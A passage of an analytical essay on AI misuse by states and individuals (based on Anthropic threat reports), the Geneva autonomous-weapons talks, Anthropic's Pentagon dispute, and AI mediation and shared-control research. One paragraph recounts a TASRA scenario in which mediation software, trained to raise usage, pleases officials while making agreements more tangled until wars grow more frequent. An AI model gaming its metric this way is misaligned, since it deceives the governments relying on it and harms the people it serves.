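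Anthropic had more trouble classifying a Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of its members were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including foreign governments, and ran an automated system that gathered the kind of material Chinese intelligence would want. But Anthropic also found that the members' hands-on break-ins all targeted victims in China, which would be unusual for a foreign intelligence operation. Anthropic calls the campaign espionage but names no state sponsor. The students may have been contractors or volunteers, or they may have been building a portfolio.

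These cases show what some individuals can do with Claude, but they don't support the stronger conclusion in CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that AI has removed the skill advantage of state hackers. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they don't show what the average criminal does. It also can't see what state hackers do with their own models, and one researcher with links to the Chinese military was running a private model alongside Claude. None of the hacking involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, and a government that obtained a model of that class without safeguards could regain an advantage.

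Intent may be a worse guide than skill was, because people can hide it. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research, some of it state-supported, that could serve either medicine or weapons. It explicitly does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, so *TASRA*'s fourth question, which is about intent, has no usable answer in these cases.

### Working for a state without being one

The surveillance and weapons cases in Anthropic's report show that private individuals do a lot of work for governments. In the largest surveillance case, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a monitoring platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had the check for a court order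 removed from the component that compiles a file on any phone number.

This case is the most clearly societal in scale of any in the report. It also fits Type 6 fairly well, since the consultant was acting for a government body, although the third question is a problem here too. Other cases are less clear. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that a contractor for Chinese state security was behind an attempt to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. It also found a company, apparently a commercial intelligence vendor, that was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location and political leaning. Such a vendor may serve a government customer for profit.

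Three of the six weapons cases came from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. In one of the Russian cases, a small team used Claude to write software for a swarm of armed drones meant to choose targets and detonate without human approval. The members said they had money from the Defence Ministry and two other Russian state programmes. Anthropic could not verify this and judged them to be freelancers, not a state entity. They are arguably Type 6 if the funding claim is true, and Type 5 if they made it up. The Yemeni group was developing guided rockets and carried out a test launch that seems to have failed. Anthropic did not say whether the group answered to any authority.

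States also commit ordinary crimes such as fraud. In 2025, Anthropic found North Korean workers using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Their wages are meant for North Korea's weapons programmes.

### What still depends on the actor

At first, it makes little difference to the victim or to Anthropic whether the attacker is a criminal or a state group, because the victim repairs its systems and Anthropic bans the accounts either way. The difference matters more for what governments can do afterwards, so they need to know who the attacker is.

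It is unclear whether AI makes attackers harder to identify. Andrew Ogles, who chaired a congressional hearing prompted in part by the Chinese espionage campaign, warned that it could (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). An attacker's skill is now a poor clue to their identity, and hackers who use stolen access keys look to the developer like the customers whose keys they stole. But a hosted model also gives its developer a new kind of evidence. In Anthropic's investigation of three Iranian propaganda operations, the users had hidden their locations but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. Investigators lose this evidence when attackers run a model on their own machines.

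Prosecution works best against private criminals in countries whose police cooperate. A prosecutor can also charge a foreign intelligence officer, but a trial is unlikely while the officer's government protects him. The Changsha students may have acted alone or worked for a ministry. If they acted alone, the Chinese police have good reason to arrest them, because there are victims in China. An arrest is much less likely if they worked for a ministry.

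Sanctions can put pressure on governments and defence companies that no court can reach, but they also create work for people who evade them. The North Korean workers are one example. Another is a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong for European goods that Russia could not buy directly. Each request looked like routine office work, so Anthropic was unlikely to recognise the scheme from any single one.

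Diplomacy requires a government that can change its policy, so it is no use against an extortionist, but it may be the only option in a case like Mali's. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local model. Malian courts or foreign governments might still be able to restrain the service.

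## AI in war: weapons talks, refusal and mediation

Mali's intelligence service relied on a consultant with a subscription to a commercial model. Critch and Russell think that protections against criminals can also hold back states without a strong AI laboratory, because they have to start from a system somebody else built. A state with a strong laboratory can train its own system without the safeguards, so Type 6, state weaponization, needs other remedies.

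Some people hope drones will make war less deadly. Two countries could send their machines to fight each other and find out who would win a war without killing anyone. Critch and Russell agree that this would be a great improvement, but warn that the same technology is close to allowing mass killing. A drone that can find, chase and destroy another drone needs few changes to do the same to a person.

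Another problem is that a drone battle without casualties would settle the dispute only through the threat of later bloodshed. The losing country would still have its soldiers, and it would have little reason to give up what the two sides were fighting over unless the winner's remaining drones could go on to attack people.

Critch and Russell suggest that computer scientists can do more than refuse to help design autonomous weapons. Researchers could also reduce the incentives for war by building AI that helps to negotiate treaties and by finding ways for rivals to share control of powerful systems. Critch and Russell call this a long shot and expect any single attempt to fail, but think the possible benefit makes it worth exploring. They do not discuss a treaty on the weapons themselves, though governments have been debating one in Geneva for more than a decade.

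### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts (GGE) met formally for 30 days to discuss the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). A late draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group changed the text again before adopting it on 4 September 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions,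 and that Washington had formally asked at least six governments to back its position.

Member states discussed the result the next week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). The chair of the expert group said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure that these weapons are used in compliance with the law of armed conflict. Brazil complained that the final version no longer mentioned that the weapons need to be reliable and predictable, or that people need to be able to trace how they were used.

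The main argument against a treaty is that existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States, Russia and Israel take this view, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). At the September meeting, Russia added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. India wanted to avoid stigmatising a technology that also has peaceful uses, and said that states face different threats.

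The Red Cross replies that humanitarian law does not deal adequately with the specific risks of these weapons. For example, a commander has to judge beforehand whether an attack would harm civilians too much, which is difficult if nobody can predict what the weapon will attack. According to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, UN human rights chief Volker Türk wants to ban systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. Austria argued in September that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way and weaken it.

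The United States told the same meeting that the experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, which lends some support to Austria's argument. The rules may be sufficient in principle, but commanders can't be sure what they require if governments haven't yet agreed on that.

Singapore made a different objection. It also hopes for binding rules, but thinks a premature treaty would achieve little if the states most able to build and use the weapons stayed out. Critch and Russell think protections against criminals cannot stop these same states.

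The history of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines partly supports Singapore. Governments negotiated it outside the Convention after failing to agree on a ban within it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but many other countries gave up their mines. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving because they feared Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can change what other states do, but it may lose members when one of those powers threatens them.

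The review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran until after four the next morning. Its Swiss chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding agreement, while Britain, France and Germany proposed leaving open whether the result would be binding. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the states agreed to work on new rules for two years, as the chair had proposed, but did not decide whether those rules would be binding.

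The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. In *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Stanciuc (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate for formal negotiations to Russia.

Many states support a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' tally midway through the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, equals more than three quarters of the Convention's membership. A year earlier, the UN General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a non-binding resolution, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Some campaigners therefore want to move the talks out of the Convention, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). That would avoid the veto, but the states that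 use it would probably not take part.

The American objection also goes beyond this treaty. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but later opposed a similar one, arguing that it could lead towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Two more years of drafting are unlikely to overcome this objection.

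### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried a limited form of refusal. It was willing to supply the US military but asked for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems.

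The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. In a February 2026 statement of the company's position, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He did not reject such weapons in principle, and offered to help the Pentagon with research on making them more reliable.

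In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

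The Pentagon has good reason to worry that a supplier could change or switch off a model that the military relies on in combat. But a developer needs some influence over a model to enforce any limit on its use. If that influence makes the developer a security risk, its only safe course is to hand over the model and trust the customer. The dispute therefore affects any developer that wants to set conditions on sales to the military, including conditions unrelated to weapons.

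By refusing, Anthropic kept its own terms and started a public argument about them, but the refusal also led to a designation that it is still fighting in court. There is no sign that the refusal prevented an autonomous weapon. Soon after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said had similar limits. Anthropic's stand may therefore have made such limits more normal, but OpenAI's agreement also meant that the Pentagon still had a leading model.

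A single developer's refusal is most effective when the customer cannot easily go elsewhere. Critch and Russell mention refusal by computer scientists in general, which would be much harder to get around. But it would face much the same difficulty as the diplomats' talks in Geneva, because it would require agreement among people in rival countries, each of whom may fear that the others will go on building.

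### The Medi game

Since wars are expensive, there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to find it. One reason he gave is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. Another is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. A mediator might help with the first problem by finding and explaining terms, but it cannot make a government tell it the truth.

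Critch and Russell propose starting with a much easier task, which they consider suitable for doctoral research. Alice can see the goal of a video game but has no controller. Bob, on the other side of the world, has the controller but doesn't know the goal. Alice can write to Bob herself or send him a message suggested by an AI assistant, Medi. The team's score is Bob's score in the game minus points for each message Alice writes herself, which represent the effort of writing an email.

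Suppose Bob can earn 100 points if he gets six instructions, and each message Alice writes takes 5 points off the team's score. If she writes all six, the team scores 70. If Medi suggests the right message four times out of six, Alice writes only two and the team scores 90. Medi's suggestions will probably be useless at first, and the research question is whether practice with many different Alices, Bobs and games would make them useful.

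The game is formally a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which several players act in turn or together, each sees only part of the situation, and all share one score. The shared score makes the problem manageable, but it also removes the conflict between players, so Alice has no reason to lie to Bob and he has no reason to distrust her messages.

In the two-sided version, Alice and Bob each have a goal, and both can take actions that affect either goal. Medi suggests messages to each of them. It can also send both the same message, which becomes a contract if they both accept. This is much closer to diplomacy, since one player can gain at the other's expense. Critch and Russell do not say how to score Medi in this version. If Medi tries to maximise the sum of the two scores, it may sacrifice Bob's goal whenever that helps Alice more than it hurts Bob.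 If it maximises the number of contracts, it may produce contracts that neither player should have accepted.

A story elsewhere in *TASRA* shows how the choice of score could go wrong. A company sells mediation software to governments and trains it to increase how much they use it. The software learns to settle small disputes in ways that please the officials involved, while making the agreements between their governments increasingly complicated. The governments come to depend on it, trade declines, and wars gradually become more frequent. Critch and Russell classify the story as Type 3 because the company meant well.

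### Tests with people

The best-known test of AI mediation involved British citizens who disagreed about public policy. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities worked with more than 5,700 participants in small groups. The participants wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system chose a statement by treating the predicted rankings as votes. The participants then criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

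People preferred the AI's statements 56 percent of the time when comparing them with statements by human mediators who had the same information. Agreement within the groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average. The researchers repeated the procedure with a representative sample of the British population and got similar results.

A second experiment was closer to dispute mediation. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 dispute scenarios and asked language models and people to choose how a mediator should intervene and to write the message. Evaluators who did not know which responses were human rated the model's choice of intervention as equal to or better than the person's in 62 percent of cases, and its message in 84 percent. These figures include ties, so they show that the models were competent but not necessarily better than people.

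Both experiments differ greatly from negotiations between states. In the first, the participants had nothing to lose, no secrets worth protecting and no obligation to act on the statement they endorsed. The second had no real parties, so nobody could reject the mediator's advice. Neither experiment could test whether an agreement would survive a change of government or a shift in the balance of power. Current models are far more capable than those of 2024 and would probably write better proposals, but better proposals don't give either side a reason to comply with an agreement.

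The measurements are also limited because participants said which statement they preferred soon after reading it, much as the officials in the *TASRA* story were pleased each time the software settled a dispute. To find out whether a mediator reduces conflict, researchers would have to follow the parties for months or years and compare them with others who had no mediator.

### Sharing control of a powerful system

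Countries might also fight over who controls a powerful AI system. If they agreed to share it instead, the system would need a rule for weighing their interests. Critch and Russell point to a difficulty with such rules, based on a theorem they proved in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017).

The theorem is about Pareto-optimal policies. A policy for running the system is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs. Such a policy maximises a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expect to get:

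w_A · E_A[U_A] + w_B · E_B[U_B]

Here w_A and w_B are the starting weights, U_A and U_B are the benefits to Alice and Bob, and E_A and E_B are averages calculated with Alice's and Bob's own probabilities. Each average is a sum over everything that might happen, with each possible course of events, h, multiplied by its probability. The system can therefore plan for each h separately. Once h has happened, it should maximise:

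w_A · P_A(h) · E_A[U_A | h] + w_B · P_B(h) · E_B[U_B | h]

Alice's weight has gone from w_A to w_A · P_A(h), her starting weight multiplied by the probability she gave in advance to what happened. Bob's weight changes in the same way, so whoever predicted events better gains influence over the system.

Suppose two countries, Alice and Bob, share a computing centre and each start with a weight of one half. Alice puts the chance of a drought next year at 80 percent, and Bob puts it at 20 percent. If the drought comes, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. If it does not come, the ratio is 1 to 4.

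The division of computing time depends on how they value it. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of a country's share, so that each extra hour is worth less than the one before, the best division is proportional to the weights. Alice gets 80 percent of the time after a drought, and Bob gets 80 percent otherwise. In advance, each expects an average share of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 percent, so both prefer this deal to an equal split. But their expectations add up to 136 percent of the computing centre, so at least one of them must be wrong. If the drought comes, Bob gets 20 percent instead of the 50 percent he would have had under an equal split.

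After five independent disagreements of this kind, all of which go Alice's way, the ratio is 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and Bob has less than a thousandth of the computing time. This may give more influence to the better forecaster, but the weights determine how much each country's interests count, and those interests don't matter less because the country's weather forecasts were wrong.

Critch and Russell describe this as a conflict between fairness and successful negotiation. A mediator could secure agreement with a plan that will probably turn out badly for Bob in a way he can't foresee. If the mediator avoids all such plans, Bob may find no plan attractive and walk away. The conflict disappears only if the parties come to share the same beliefs. Medi could help by showing Bob why Alice expects a drought. If they settled on the same probability, they would have nothing left to bet on, and with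 equal starting weights they would split the computing time equally.

Governments would have reason to resist this, because explaining a forecast may reveal what their spies know. They would also have trouble keeping a deal that had turned out badly for them. The theorem assumes the system will carry out the policy whatever happens, but a country with a 20 percent share of a computing centre and a large army may try to seize the rest.

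One remedy would be to guarantee each side a minimum share. If neither country's share could fall below 30 percent, each would expect 62 percent in advance instead of 68. This deal is worse for both by the theorem's standard, but the loser would have less reason to break it.
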